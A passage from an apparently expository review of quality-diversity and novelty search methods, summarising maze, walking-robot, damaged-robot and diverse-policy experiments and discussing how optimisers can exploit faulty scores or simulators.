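More testing can make an exploit harder to displace, because averaging reduces random error but doesn't correct a faulty score. Suppose that H and E share a cell and that each test has a random error with a standard deviation of 2. In a single comparison, H beats E by luck about 14% of the time. If the search averages 25 tests of each, H wins fewer than one in ten million comparisons.

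Re-testing can expose a fault that appears only occasionally, but an exploit that works every time will score just as high again. If a machine really throws 5 metres but its simulator reports 500 metres in one test out of a hundred, a single lucky test would make it an elite. Over many tests, its average is about 10 metres, twice the true distance, while its median is 5, so re-testing works especially well if the user looks at the median. Flageat and Cully use the median for their corrected archives, although they found little difference between the median and the average on their own tasks.

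Systematic errors in a score can do harm even without noise. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied small artificial environments where they could calculate the average reward of each behaviour directly, without noisy tests. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, used one as the true reward, and blended the two to make proxies of varying accuracy. Then they optimised each proxy with increasing strength. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward peaked and then fell as optimisation continued.

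That percentage depends on how they generated the rewards, so it doesn't estimate how often practical searches go wrong. The experiments had no archives, but they show that removing random error isn't enough to make strong optimisation safe. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping the optimisation before the true reward falls. MAP-Elites has no such rule within a cell, so a user who wants to return to an earlier, less optimised solution has to save the displaced elites separately.

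The user has to measure something other than the score, such as where the ball lands, to expose a reliable exploit. If this check is noisy, choosing the best of several elites brings back selection bias. With ten equally good elites and one check of each, the winner looks about 1.54 standard deviations better than it is. Fresh checks on the winner alone give an unbiased estimate of its value, provided the user doesn't use the result to choose again.

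## Controlled experiments on deceptive tasks

Most controlled experiments on diversity and premature convergence use simulated mazes, because an experimenter can create deception by placing dead ends close to the goal and can check directly whether a robot has reached the goal.

### Novelty search in two mazes

Lehman and Stanley evolved neural networks to steer a robot through mazes, using sensors for nearby walls and the direction of the goal. They compared three ways of choosing parents. One selected for novelty, with the robot's final position as the descriptor, one rewarded a shorter straight-line distance from that position to the goal, and one chose at random. All three used NEAT with the same settings, and each had 40 runs per maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run. A robot solved the maze if it finished within five units of the goal.

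| Parents chosen by | Medium maze: runs solved | Medium maze: mean evaluations to a solution | Hard maze: runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |
| Objective | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
| Random choice | 21 of 40 | – | 4 of 40 |

In the medium maze, the dead ends only slowed the objective-based search. In the hard maze, a robot has to pass through low-scoring areas before it can reach the goal, and choosing parents by the objective worked no better than choosing them at random. The paper reports three successes for the objective-based search in one passage and four in a later one. More time would probably not have helped, because the average scores changed little after the first 75,000 evaluations. Novelty search's successful runs took 35,109 evaluations on average.

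The objective-based search lost even though NEAT's species and fitness sharing gave it some protection against premature convergence. The experiment therefore compares genetic diversity with behavioral diversity, and genetic diversity was not enough in the hard maze. Lehman and Stanley also report that Jean-Baptiste Mouret replicated the maze results in 2009 with an algorithm without this genetic protection. In his experiments, novelty alone found solutions fastest, while novelty combined with the objective found more exact ones.

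Novelty search lost its advantage when Lehman and Stanley removed two of the hard maze's outer walls. Robots could then drive into the empty space outside, where a slightly different heading always led somewhere new. Novelty search solved this maze in 5 of 100 runs and objective-based search in 2, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

They also changed the descriptor while leaving the walls in place:

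- More detail: they recorded the robot's position 200 times during each test, which gave a descriptor of 400 numbers. Novelty search still solved the hard maze consistently, with no significant loss of speed.
- Less detail: they divided the maze into a grid and treated all final positions in the same square as identical. They tried 24 grid sizes with 40 runs each, and only 4 of the 960 runs failed to find a solution within 500,000 evaluations. The slowest search used a grid of four squares by four and took 117,107 evaluations on average.
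- The score as descriptor: they described each robot only by its distance from the goal. Novelty search then solved the maze in just 11 of 40 runs, because this merged robots on opposite sides of the goal.

The number of behaviours a descriptor can distinguish therefore doesn't predict success by itself. A grid of 16 squares was enough, while a precise measurement of distance mostly failed.

### A robot that learns to walk

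In Lehman and Stanley's second task, which had no walls, a simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to walk as far as possible. The network controlling it received only two inputs, one per foot, indicating whether that foot was touching the ground. Most early networks made the robot fall over. A network that swings the legs rhythmically may make the robot fall sooner than one that lunges forward, so selecting for distance can discard the rhythm that walking needs.

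Across 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search travelled 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 metres for those from objective-based search. The single best walker covered 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with objective-based search. About 80% of the novelty runs found a rhythmic gait, while more than 40% of the objective-based runs settled on a gait of fewer than four steps.

The walking result is less decisive than the hard maze result. Distances varied widely between novelty search runs, with a standard deviation of 2.57 metres, so a single run might well have produced a poor walker. But the walking result shows the same effect on a task where the deception comes from the mechanics of balance instead of from walls that the experimenters placed. Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is better than objective-based search in general. They expect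 it to struggle on tasks such as pattern classification, where nothing comparable to walls or gravity limits the possible behaviours.

### Which solutions the descriptor should treat as alike

Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, offer an explanation of when a descriptor works. They start from a genome's prospects, meaning the scores that its descendants are likely to have. To keep the definition simple, they consider only descendants produced by mutation:

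P₀(x, y) = 1 if x = y, and 0 otherwise

Pₖ(x, y) = Σ_z Pₖ₋₁(x, z) · m(z, y)

Dₖ(x, f) = the sum of Pₖ(x, y) over all genomes y that score f

Here m(z, y) is the probability that mutating z produces y, so Pₖ(x, y) is the probability that x's descendant after k generations is y. Dₖ(x, f) is the probability that x's descendant after k generations scores f. Two genomes have equal prospects if Dₖ is the same for both at every k and f.

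Their illustration is a four-by-four grid in which each square is a genome. The goal is the corner (3, 3), and a genome's score is 6 minus the number of horizontal and vertical steps to that corner. A child is equally likely to be a copy of its parent or any adjacent genome. The corners (3, 0) and (0, 3) have equal prospects because the grid is symmetrical, but the genomes (0, 0) and (1, 0) have different prospects. If only horizontal and vertical neighbours count as adjacent, half the children of (1, 0) score 2, while no child of (0, 0) can.

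A descriptor can either separate two genomes or merge them, which gives four cases:

| | Equal prospects | Unequal prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptor separates them | Wasteful: the search explores both (3, 0) and (0, 3), although one would do | Useful: the search can follow up both (1, 0) and (2, 0) |
| Descriptor merges them | Useful: (1, 0) and (0, 1) count as one behaviour, so there is less to explore | Risky: once the search has seen (0, 0), it may neglect (1, 0) |

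To test this, Kistemaker and Whiteson used a larger, 100-by-100 grid. Each genome now held four points on the grid, but only the first had to reach the far corner. With all four points in the descriptor, 29 of 70 runs failed within two million evaluations, because the search kept collecting new arrangements of the three points that didn't matter. The search took 63,440 evaluations on average when the descriptor included only the first point.

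They then halved the number of behaviours in two different ways. Folding the grid along the diagonal from start to goal merges squares with equal prospects, and this reduced the average to 27,427 evaluations. Folding it along the other diagonal leaves the same number of behaviours but merges the starting corner with the goal, and only 6 of 70 runs succeeded. This is strong evidence that which behaviours a descriptor merges matters more than how many.

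Merging genomes whose prospects are similar but not equal can still help if the descriptor had treated them as very different. In a smaller grid with a wall across part of it, one such change more than halved the number of evaluations. Merging close neighbours never sped up the search, and slowed it once the merged squares became too wide for a mutation to cross easily, much as wide cells delay MAP-Elites in the proofs.

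This explanation also fits the maze with missing walls. Most robots that drive off into the open are equally unlikely to reach the goal, but their final positions all differ, so the descriptor needlessly treats them as different.

The result with the 400-number descriptor seems harder to explain, since the descriptor should separate many robots with equal prospects. Lehman and Stanley suggest that NEAT protects the search by starting with small networks, which produce simple behaviours first. Kistemaker and Whiteson propose another reason, which is that recording a robot's earlier positions added few new distinctions because, in their own runs in the hard maze, those positions correlated strongly with the final one. In the medium maze the correlation was weaker and, as their account predicts, a descriptor with only the final position worked better than one with eight positions.

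A third, star-shaped maze did not fit the pattern. The correlation there was only slightly higher than in the medium maze, but using the final position alone made the search much slower. Kistemaker and Whiteson suspect that many robots got stuck in the maze's narrow corridors, so that robots with very different networks ended up in nearly the same place, but they concede that this explanation may be incomplete.

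The account also doesn't give designers a method for choosing a descriptor. To work out the prospects of every genome, a designer would have to know every score, and would then have no need to search. Kistemaker and Whiteson conclude that finding a good descriptor may be as hard as solving the original problem.

### Aligned descriptors in harder mazes

*Quality Diversity*, by Pugh and colleagues, compared descriptors based on a robot's final position with those based on the directions it faced, and shows how much a poor descriptor can harm a search. Its two harder mazes have four routes to the goal, several large dead ends and a time limit too short for a robot to enter a dead end and still finish. The study ran each of 15 versions of the algorithms 20 times in every maze, with a million evaluations per run in the harder two.

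All the searches guided only by directions did worse than objective-based search in these two mazes. Only one of them solved the hardest maze, and it found just two solutions in 20 runs. Kistemaker and Whiteson's account offers an explanation. Two robots can face the same sequence of directions in different parts of the maze, so the descriptor can treat robots with very different prospects as the same.

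Guiding the search by direction was also a poor way to collect variety in directions in the hardest maze. Pugh and colleagues calculated every QD score on a grid of directions, whichever descriptor had guided the search. In the small maze, which every version solved, the QD algorithms guided by direction generally scored higher than those guided by final position. In the hardest maze, the order reversed. A search that can't get past the first dead ends can only fill its cells with robots stuck there. Novelty search with both descriptors, plus local competition among robots that faced similar directions, was among the best in all three mazes.

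Pugh and colleagues suggest checking whether a descriptor is aligned by running novelty search with that descriptor alone and seeing whether it makes more progress than an objective-based search. This is much more practical than calculating prospects, but it requires a set of runs before the real search begins.

A designer may not have to choose every feature by hand. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, 2014) introduces a fixed procedure that turns a formal description of a task into a descriptor, which records quantities such as the average distance between robots and the number still active. The paper tests the procedure on three tasks for groups of simulated robots. In one, the robots had to leave through a gate that closed 15 seconds after the first robot passed, so a robot that rushed out could trap the rest.

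In all three tasks, selecting for novelty and the objective together reached significantly higher scores than selecting for the objective alone, which often converged on local optima. The automatic descriptors had 21 to 27 numbers, while the expert-designed ones had four. The expert-designed descriptors led to somewhat higher scores in two of the tasks, but Gomes and colleagues saw no clear difference between the best robots when they watched them. Selecting for the objective as well as novelty may have kept the search from exploring differences irrelevant to the tasks.

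### A hundred generated mazes

Results from one or two mazes may depend on their layout. Feiden and Garcke (2023), in *Overcoming Deceptive Rewards with Quality-Diversity*, generated 100 mazes on a six-by-six grid, with the start and the goal in opposite corners, and ran each method six times on every maze. A robot that failed to reach the goal in 72 steps received a reward based on its straight-line distance from the goal, so any dead end could trap the search.

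The experiments compared four kinds of method. Soft actor-critic is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that explores by making its actions partly random. The evolution strategies keep five networks and test small random changes to estimate how to adjust them to increase reward, novelty or both. MAP-Elites stores solutions in a fixed grid. Voronoi-Elites uses an archive without a grid, and when the archive exceeds 72 solutions, it deletes the worse of the two most similar ones. Every 20 generations, an "extinction event" shrinks the archive to 20 solutions.

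| Method | Descriptor | Mazes solved by the final result | Mazes solved at any point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | None | 16.3% | 18.3% |
| Evolution strategy, reward only | None | 17.7% | 60% |
| Evolution strategy, novelty only | Final position | 19.7% | 64.2% |
| Evolution strategy, both | Final position | 21.9% | 63.5% |
| MAP-Elites | Final position | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| MAP-Elites | Directions of movement | 86.8% | 86.8% |
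| Voronoi-Elites | Final position | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| Voronoi-Elites | Directions of movement | 89.5% | 89.5% |

The last column gives the fairer comparison, because anyone running an evolution strategy could save the first network that reached the goal. By that measure, the archives' advantage is much smaller but still considerable. Rewarding novelty barely helped the evolution strategies, raising their success from 60% to about 64%. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the archive, because MAP-Elites differs from the evolution strategies in how it produces new networks as well as in which ones it keeps. An ordinary genetic algorithm with the same mutations would have been a closer control.

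Directions did not harm MAP-Elites here, as they did in Pugh and colleagues' harder mazes. One likely reason is that Feiden and Garcke recorded the direction in which the robot mainly moved during each fifth of its run, while Pugh and colleagues recorded the direction it faced. In a small maze, the direction of movement is a good indication of where the robot has gone. The mazes may also have been too easy for the difference to show.

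QD score did not predict which methods solved the most mazes. Among the MAP-Elites versions, the one that used directions as its descriptor had the highest QD score and the one that used final positions had the lowest, yet they solved the same number of mazes. Three versions of Voronoi-Elites had QD scores between those two and solved more mazes than either. Feiden and Garcke explain that a descriptor based on directions allows many solutions to gather near the goal, which raises the score without getting any of them past the last wall. Final positions force the archive to include robots in distant corners, which lowers the score.

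Average reward was misleading too. The strategy that selected only for novelty had an average reward of 0.24, compared with 0.58 for soft actor-critic, but its final networks solved slightly more mazes. Since researchers usually judge new QD algorithms by their QD scores, they may be overlooking changes that make a search better at escaping local optima.

### Escaping without a descriptor

The experiments so far might suggest that a search needs a descriptor to escape deception. Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023), in *Objectives Are All You Need*, tested an alternative that has none. They divided the objective into parts and chose parents by lexicase selection, which works as follows:

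1. Put the parts of the objective in random order.
2. Keep only the candidates with the best score on the first part.
3. Among those, keep the best on the second part, and continue until one candidate remains or no parts are left.
4. Shuffle the parts again to choose the next parent.

A candidate that excels at one part can become a parent whenever that part comes first, even if its total score is poor. In the maze, the objective was progress towards the goal, and each part was the progress a robot made within one region. A robot that moves away from the goal on a detour can therefore become a parent if it makes good progress in a later region.

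The other task was the knight's tour, in which a chess knight has to visit each of the board's 64 squares exactly once. The score was the number of squares visited before the first mistake. This objective is deceptive because a tour that misses only one square may have to change almost completely to include it. Each part counted the squares visited in one section of the board.

Lexicase selection found longer tours than MAP-Elites did with the same number of evaluations when the objective was divided into 16 or 64 parts. Both methods solved the maze, but lexicase selection solved it sooner and achieved a higher QD score. The same algorithm failed to solve the maze when the objective was not divided. Dividing the objective by time instead of by region worked about as well, so the advantage did not depend on giving the algorithm the robot's location.

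This is good evidence that a search can escape some traps without measuring diversity. It is much weaker evidence that diversity is unnecessary, because lexicase selection tends to preserve diversity by choosing different specialists as parents, which is partly why Boldi and colleagues chose it.

The comparison is also fairly small, with ten runs per method and plain MAP-Elites as the only baseline. In the knight's tour, MAP-Elites described each tour by the square where it ended, which is probably a poor guide to whether the tour can lead to a complete one. A better descriptor might have narrowed the gap. Lexicase selection needs an objective that divides into meaningful parts.

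### Random sampling as a rival

In *Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots*, Mattson, Clark and Brown (2023) compared novelty search with random sampling. They wanted to know what a swarm of 24 very simple robots could do when some followed one set of rules and the rest followed another. Each method produced 5,000 swarms. A program sorted each collection into 20 clusters, and a person looked at one swarm from each cluster and counted the distinct, interesting behaviours.

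Whether novelty search beat random sampling depended on the descriptor. With features designed for swarms, such as average speed and how widely the robots scattered, the better version of novelty search found 8.3 to 8.7 behaviours on average, depending on how the program formed the clusters, while random sampling found 5.7 to 7.3. With a descriptor from ResNet18, a network trained to classify ordinary photographs, novelty search found 4.0 to 5.7 behaviours and random sampling found 7.0 to 8.7. Random sampling's best average therefore matched that of automated novelty search.

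The person's labels help explain the failure. When novelty search used the photograph network, the person saw nothing interesting in 61% to 72% of the swarms that represented its clusters, compared with 27% for random sampling. Mattson and colleagues suggest that much of the search went to disorderly movements that the network distinguished but that looked alike to a person.

The novelty score here was a proxy for variety that a person would recognise, and the search raised the score without increasing that variety. The person's judgement acted as an independent check. It also improved the search when Mattson and colleagues used it earlier. They showed a person the three most novel swarms of each generation, 150 in all, and the person saved an average of 16.7 distinct behaviours, compared with about 12 from 150 random swarms.

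These averages come from only three runs of each method, and the researchers did the labelling themselves. The task also had no goal to reach and no local optimum to escape, so the result doesn't contradict the maze experiments. It does show why such comparisons should include random sampling, since an archive full of novel behaviour could otherwise be mistaken for a success.

### What reaching the goal can show

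On deceptive tasks like these, diversity-preserving search does better than a search for the highest score, provided that the descriptor suits the task. The evidence from the hard maze is especially strong, and other researchers have found similar advantages with different algorithms and many more mazes. But with an unsuitable descriptor, diversity-preserving search can do worse.

The second question is harder to answer because reaching the goal is what the experimenters wanted. Straight-line distance is an imperfect proxy, since a robot in a dead end near the goal outscores one that is further away but on the right route. This makes the proxy hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition. But only a robot at the goal gets the highest score, so the proxy and the goal agree at the maximum. The mazes therefore show that diversity can help a search get past a false local peak in the proxy, but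 they don't test whether it helps when the proxy's highest peak is false.

If the simulator had a gap in one wall, a robot could slip through it to the goal. Novelty search rewards exploiting a simulator fault like any other new behaviour, and here the robot would also pass the success test. A controlled experiment on exploits would have to plant such a fault, hide it from the search and count how often each method's final choice relied on it.

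The same difficulty arises in video games that award points only after a long series of correct moves. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga et al., 2021) describes Go-Explore, a method that records the situations it has reached, returns to one of them and explores from there. This preserves stepping stones that have not yet earned any points. But points won through a bug count the same as points won by playing as the game's designers intended, so a high score alone can't show that the search has avoided exploits.

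## Experiments with sets of diverse policies

In the maze experiments, nothing changed after a robot reached the goal, but robots in use face broken parts, steep ground and other conditions absent from training. A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each situation, such as which motors to turn when a foot touches the ground. The policy with the best training score may depend on something that later changes. If the search has also kept policies that do the task in other ways, one of them may still work.

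*One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) compares learning diverse policies to remembering several paths through a forest. Someone who knows only the shortest path is stuck when it becomes blocked.

### How changed conditions resemble a faulty score

A training score is a proxy for performance under later conditions. A policy that relies heavily on one leg may score well in training but badly once that leg breaks, so it looks like an exploit of the training score.

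The resemblance is only partial. A search favours exploits because they score high, but a leg breaks for reasons unrelated to the search, so the search has no particular tendency to pick the policies that the break will ruin. The robot can also measure its speed correctly after the break, whereas re-testing a reliable exploit doesn't expose it.

Simulator errors are a closer match, because a search run in simulation favours policies that benefit from them, and a trial on the physical robot can expose them.

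### Gaits for a damaged robot

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues gave a six-legged robot an archive of gaits and then damaged its legs. Each gait consists of 36 numbers that control the robot's 18 motors. To build the archive, MAP-Elites tested 40 million gaits in a simulation of the intact robot and scored each by the distance it covered in five seconds. The descriptor was the share of time that each leg touched the ground. It had five levels per leg, which gives 15,625 cells. The search took two weeks on a 16-core computer and filled about 13,000 cells.

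The damaged robot then searches this archive by trial:

1. Predict: take each gait's simulated speed as its predicted speed on the physical robot.
2. Choose: pick the gait with the highest predicted speed, plus a small bonus for uncertainty.
3. Test: walk with that gait for five seconds and measure the distance with an onboard camera.
4. Update: correct the prediction for that gait and, to a lesser extent, for gaits with similar descriptors.
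5. Stop if the fastest gait so far reaches 90% of the highest speed still predicted for any gait. Otherwise, choose again.

The fourth step uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates untested values from tested ones nearby. After one test, of gait y, and ignoring measurement noise, the correction is

new prediction for x = P(x) + k(x, y) · (measured speed of y − P(y))

where P is the simulated speed and k falls from 1 for identical descriptors towards 0 for very different ones. Suppose the simulated speeds are 0.30 metres a second for gait A, 0.28 for a similar gait B and 0.25 for a very different gait C. The robot tries A and manages only 0.05, a shortfall of 0.25. If k is 0.8 for A and B, the prediction for B drops by 0.20 to 0.08. The prediction for C stays at 0.25, so the robot tries C next and doesn't spend a trial on B.

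Cully and colleagues ran this procedure 40 times in each of six conditions, and compared the results with a standard hand-designed gait.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | Gait found by trial, median (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
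| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four conditions with unrepaired damage, recovery took a median of 66 seconds and eight trials. Only 2 of the 240 runs used up 20 trials without meeting the stopping rule.

Cully and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones mattered. They ran each version 480 times on a simulated robot with one leg missing.

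| How the robot looked for a gait | Median speed after 17 trials (m/s) | After 150 trials (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Random picks from the archive | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Archive and Gaussian process, without the simulated speeds | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Archive and policy gradient (small local changes) | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Gaussian process on the 36 numbers, no archive | 0.04 | 0.08 |
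| Policy gradient on the 36 numbers, no archive | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Random picks from the archive beat both methods that had no archive, so the archive contributed more than the careful choice of trials. But the methods without an archive also lacked the 40 million simulated tests used to build it. No version gave the robot a large collection of similar fast gaits, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of variety from that of extra computation.

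After the robot lost its middle left leg, the gaits in the archive that were still fast included those that had used this leg least, which is more direct evidence that variety helped. Results were also similar with other descriptors, even six features drawn at random from a list of 63. In the mazes, by contrast, a poor descriptor could ruin a search.

The approach requires a machine that can do its task in several ways. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) observes that good policies for an intact robot can be expected to work after damage mainly when the robot is complex, such as a humanoid or a robot with many legs.

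### Rewarding policies for being different

Reinforcement-learning methods usually keep far fewer policies than an archive does, and reward them for differing from one another. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced a method, DIAYN, that does this without any task reward. At the start of each episode, it draws a skill number z at random and feeds it to the policy network. A second network, the discriminator, sees the current state s, such as the positions of the robot's joints, and guesses which skill is running. The policy's reward is

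r̃(s) = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where q is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct skill and p is the probability of drawing that skill. With five skills, p is 0.2. If the discriminator is certain and correct, the reward is 1.61. If it guesses at chance level, the reward is 0, and if it gives the correct skill only 5%, the reward is −1.39.

The full objective is I(S; Z) + H(A | S, Z), where the first term is the mutual information, which measures how much the state reveals about the skill, and the second is the entropy, which measures how random each skill's actions are. With DIAYN, a simulated two-legged runner learned skills that included running forwards, running backwards and doing flips. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk in curves, but not to walk in a straight line.

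Useful variety usually has to include doing the task. SMERL, the method of Kumar and colleagues, therefore adds DIAYN's reward r̃ to the task reward r, but only when a policy already performs well:

reward = r + α r̃ if R(π) ≥ R* − ε, and r otherwise

R(π) is the total task reward that policy π earns in an episode, and α sets the size of the bonus. R* is the best total that an ordinary agent reached in an earlier training run. If R* is 100 and ε is 10, a policy that earns 85 receives only the task reward, while one that earns 92 also receives the bonus for being recognisable.

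Kumar and colleagues prove that each deterministic policy within ε of the best is the best policy in some altered environment. They consider only altered environments whose best policy is near-optimal in the training environment and behaves the same way in both. A set of all near-optimal policies would therefore include the best policy for every such environment. In their experiments, however, SMERL learns only five or six policies, and a failed motor often changes how a policy moves, which breaks the proof's assumption. The proof gives a reason to expect robustness in these experiments but doesn't guarantee it.

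DvD, short for Diversity via Determinants, measures the variety of a whole population at once. Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe each policy by the actions it takes in a sample of states. They calculate the similarity of every pair, from 0 to 1, and arrange these values in a matrix K. DvD then maximises

Σᵢ R(πᵢ) + λ det(K)

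For two policies with similarity k, the determinant is 1 − k², so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. In larger populations, a single pair of duplicates makes it 0.

An average of pairwise distances lacks this property. Suppose four policies lie on a line from 0 to 10. Placing two at each end gives an average distance of 6.7, while spacing them evenly gives 5.6. Maximising the average would therefore produce two pairs of duplicates. DvD also switches λ between 0 and 0.5 during training, favouring the value that has more often led to a higher reward.

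DvD's main tests bear on premature convergence because the conditions didn't change after training. In one, an agent earned more reward the closer it was to a goal behind a wall. DvD got round the wall in all ten runs, while an ordinary evolution strategy and one with a novelty bonus did not. In another, a simulated humanoid could score about 5,000 by standing still, because each moment upright earned a bonus. Over seven runs, the median best score was 6,091 with DvD, 5,654 with five policies and no diversity term, and 5,727 with a single policy. The gain is modest but statistically significant, and the five-policy control suggests that it didn't come only from having more policies.

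Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, turn the requirement to perform well into a constraint:

maximise ½ Σᵢ minⱼ≠ᵢ ‖ψᵢ − ψⱼ‖², subject to v(πᵢ) ≥ α v* for every policy

Here ψᵢ is the average of the features that policy i encounters, such as joint positions and speeds, so the sum rewards each policy for its distance from its nearest neighbour. The value v(πᵢ) is the policy's average task reward. One policy trains on task reward alone and is used to estimate v*. For each of the others, the algorithm increases the weight on task reward when the policy's value is below the threshold and reduces it when the value is above. *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (2024) points out that this rule assumes v* is positive. If the best policy scored −100 and α were 0.9, the threshold would be −90, which no policy could reach.

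With α at 0.9, DOMiNO found ten ways for a simulated walker to stand, including on both legs, on either leg and with the legs spread. Zahavy and colleagues also tried a fixed weighting of task reward and diversity, but the resulting policies tended to jump from all diversity to none as the weights changed. SMERL's rule could match DOMiNO's after careful tuning, but the bonus that worked best for ten policies produced no diversity in sets of other sizes.

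### Tests under changed dynamics

Kumar and colleagues tested SMERL on three simulated robots. After training, they put an obstacle in the way, pushed on a joint or switched off some motors. Each of the five policies ran one episode in the changed environment. The policy with the highest reward then ran five more episodes, which gave the reported score.

SMERL was at least as robust as ordinary reinforcement learning on every combination of robot and change, whether the ordinary method had one policy or five. The five-policy version had as many attempts to choose from as SMERL, so SMERL's advantage over it suggests that variety helped. Each method had only three training runs, though, and nearly everything failed under the largest changes. Adding DIAYN's reward at all times, without SMERL's threshold, worked better than SMERL when the walker's motors failed.

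On one robot, the individual policies' training scores were a poor predictor of which ones would cope with a push. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Force on the joint | Policy with the best training score | Best of the five policies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (training) | −72.3 | −72.3 (policy 5) |
| 100 | −83.8 | −83.8 (policy 5) |
| 300 | −424.1 | −222.7 (policy 1) |
| 500 | −669.5 | −283.7 (policy 3) |
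| 700 | −913.9 | −769.7 (policy 3) |
| 900 | −1,282.5 | −1,238.3 (policy 2) |

Policy 3, the best under forces of 500 and 700, scored worst in training. The winners in the last column were chosen after the results were known, so that column probably overstates the gain a little. At a force of 900, all five policies did badly and the choice between them hardly mattered.

Zahavy and colleagues ran a similar test with 20 training runs per method. They changed the body or the physics of a simulated walker in four ways, and in a fifth test repeatedly cut the power to two joints. They ran each of ten policies ten times under the new conditions, chose the best and ran it 40 more times. Under small changes, DOMiNO did about as well as a single policy trained only for reward. Under larger ones, it earned roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much reward. This ratio can mislead when all the methods do about equally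 well or badly. Zahavy and colleagues also say they were testing their own approach, not trying to show that it beats earlier ones.

### Unfamiliar partners

A new teammate is another kind of changed condition. Two agents that always train together can settle on an arbitrary convention, such as passing on the left, and collide with anyone who passes on the right. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) addressed this with fictitious co-play, a method that trains a single policy with varied partners.

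One experiment used a cooking game in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn the same reward for each bowl of soup they deliver. First, 32 agents trained separately, each playing with copies of itself. Each agent was saved before training, halfway through and at the end. A new agent then trained with all 96 saved versions as partners. These versions never changed, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

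| Partner absent from training | All 96 versions | Fully trained versions only | Fully trained only, with varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Skilled agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

The figures are average deliveries per game. Partners of different skill levels helped most. Varying the size and memory of the partners' networks helped when all the partners were fully trained, but added nothing when they already differed in skill.

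Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online, each of whom played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents. Teams with a fictitious co-play agent delivered the most soup on average, and people preferred these agents to all the others. The other agents included one trained with a model that imitated human play, although that model had learned from fairly little data.

This is strong evidence that training with varied partners can help an agent work with unfamiliar ones. However, it comes from a single game, and the benefit came from variety among the partners used to train a single final policy.

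### Differences that don't matter

A set of policies can score well on diversity while differing only in trivial ways. If five walkers have the same gait but hold their heads at slightly different angles, a discriminator can learn to tell them apart. DIAYN can then give each of them the full reward, even though their shared gait makes them useless as backups for one another if a leg breaks.

Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge this problem and address it with the entropy term in their objective. When each skill acts as randomly as possible, small differences become hard to detect, so the skills have to differ more to remain recognisable. They also compare states rather than actions, because an observer can't tell how hard a robot grips a cup if the cup doesn't move. DvD compares actions, so it may count differences that have no effect. Its determinant prevents only those duplicates that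 the chosen similarity measure can detect.

DOMiNO depends just as much on its features. Zahavy and colleagues warn that comparing raw camera images may not lead to meaningful variety, so they trained some sets on features learned by the network instead. These sets were about as diverse as those trained on joint positions and speeds, whether diversity was measured with the learned features or with the positions and speeds. This shows that the two measures roughly agree on that task, but not that either captures the differences that matter.

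Changing the conditions is a better test of whether policies differ meaningfully, because policies that differ only trivially should fail together. Under a force of 300, one SMERL policy scored −222.7 and another scored −1,238.7, so they did not fail together. This shows only that their differences matter for that change, since policies with very different rhythms could still all depend on the same motor.

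### Choosing a policy from the set

A diverse set of policies is useful under new conditions only if there is a way to select the right one, and most of these experiments used new trials to do that.

| Experiment | Trials before the final choice | What the trials measured |
|---|---|---|
| Cully and colleagues, damaged legs | 8 walks (median) | Speed of the physical robot |
| SMERL | 5 episodes | Task reward in the changed environment |
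| DOMiNO | 100 episodes | Task reward in the changed environment |
| DvD | None, since conditions stayed the same | – |
| Fictitious co-play | None, since there was only one policy | – |

The SMERL and DOMiNO trials used the same kind of reward as training. They therefore show that a varied set of policies can cope with a changed environment, but they provide little evidence about exploits, because a policy that exploited a fault in the reward could also win the trials. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that SMERL's robustness is limited by how well the reward matches the task. Strouse and colleagues similarly expect poor partners if the game's reward doesn't fit how people approach the game.

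Cully and colleagues come closer to testing for exploits, because physical trials check the simulator independently. In a separate run of 20 million tests, the fastest simulated gait reached 0.40 metres a second, while the gaits chosen on the intact physical robot reached 0.32. The simulator probably overestimated the speed of some gaits, although the 90% stopping rule may also explain part of the gap.

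Another experiment used a robot arm that had to drop a ball into a bin. MAP-Elites built the arm's archive by rewarding similar angles at all eight joints, with the gripper's position as the descriptor. The damaged arm then chose among the elites by distance from the bin, which the search had not optimised. In 12 of 14 damage conditions, it got within five centimetres of the bin's centre in every run. In the other two, it succeeded in 60% and 80% of runs, because the positions that would have worked were outside the archive. An archive can therefore be used for a goal other than its own objective if its descriptor covers the relevant differences and the trials measure that goal.

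The trials can also give wrong results. When damage made the walking robot flip over, its camera system sometimes registered several metres of travel. Cully and colleagues counted any distance above two metres as zero, since the search could otherwise have selected a fall as the fastest gait.

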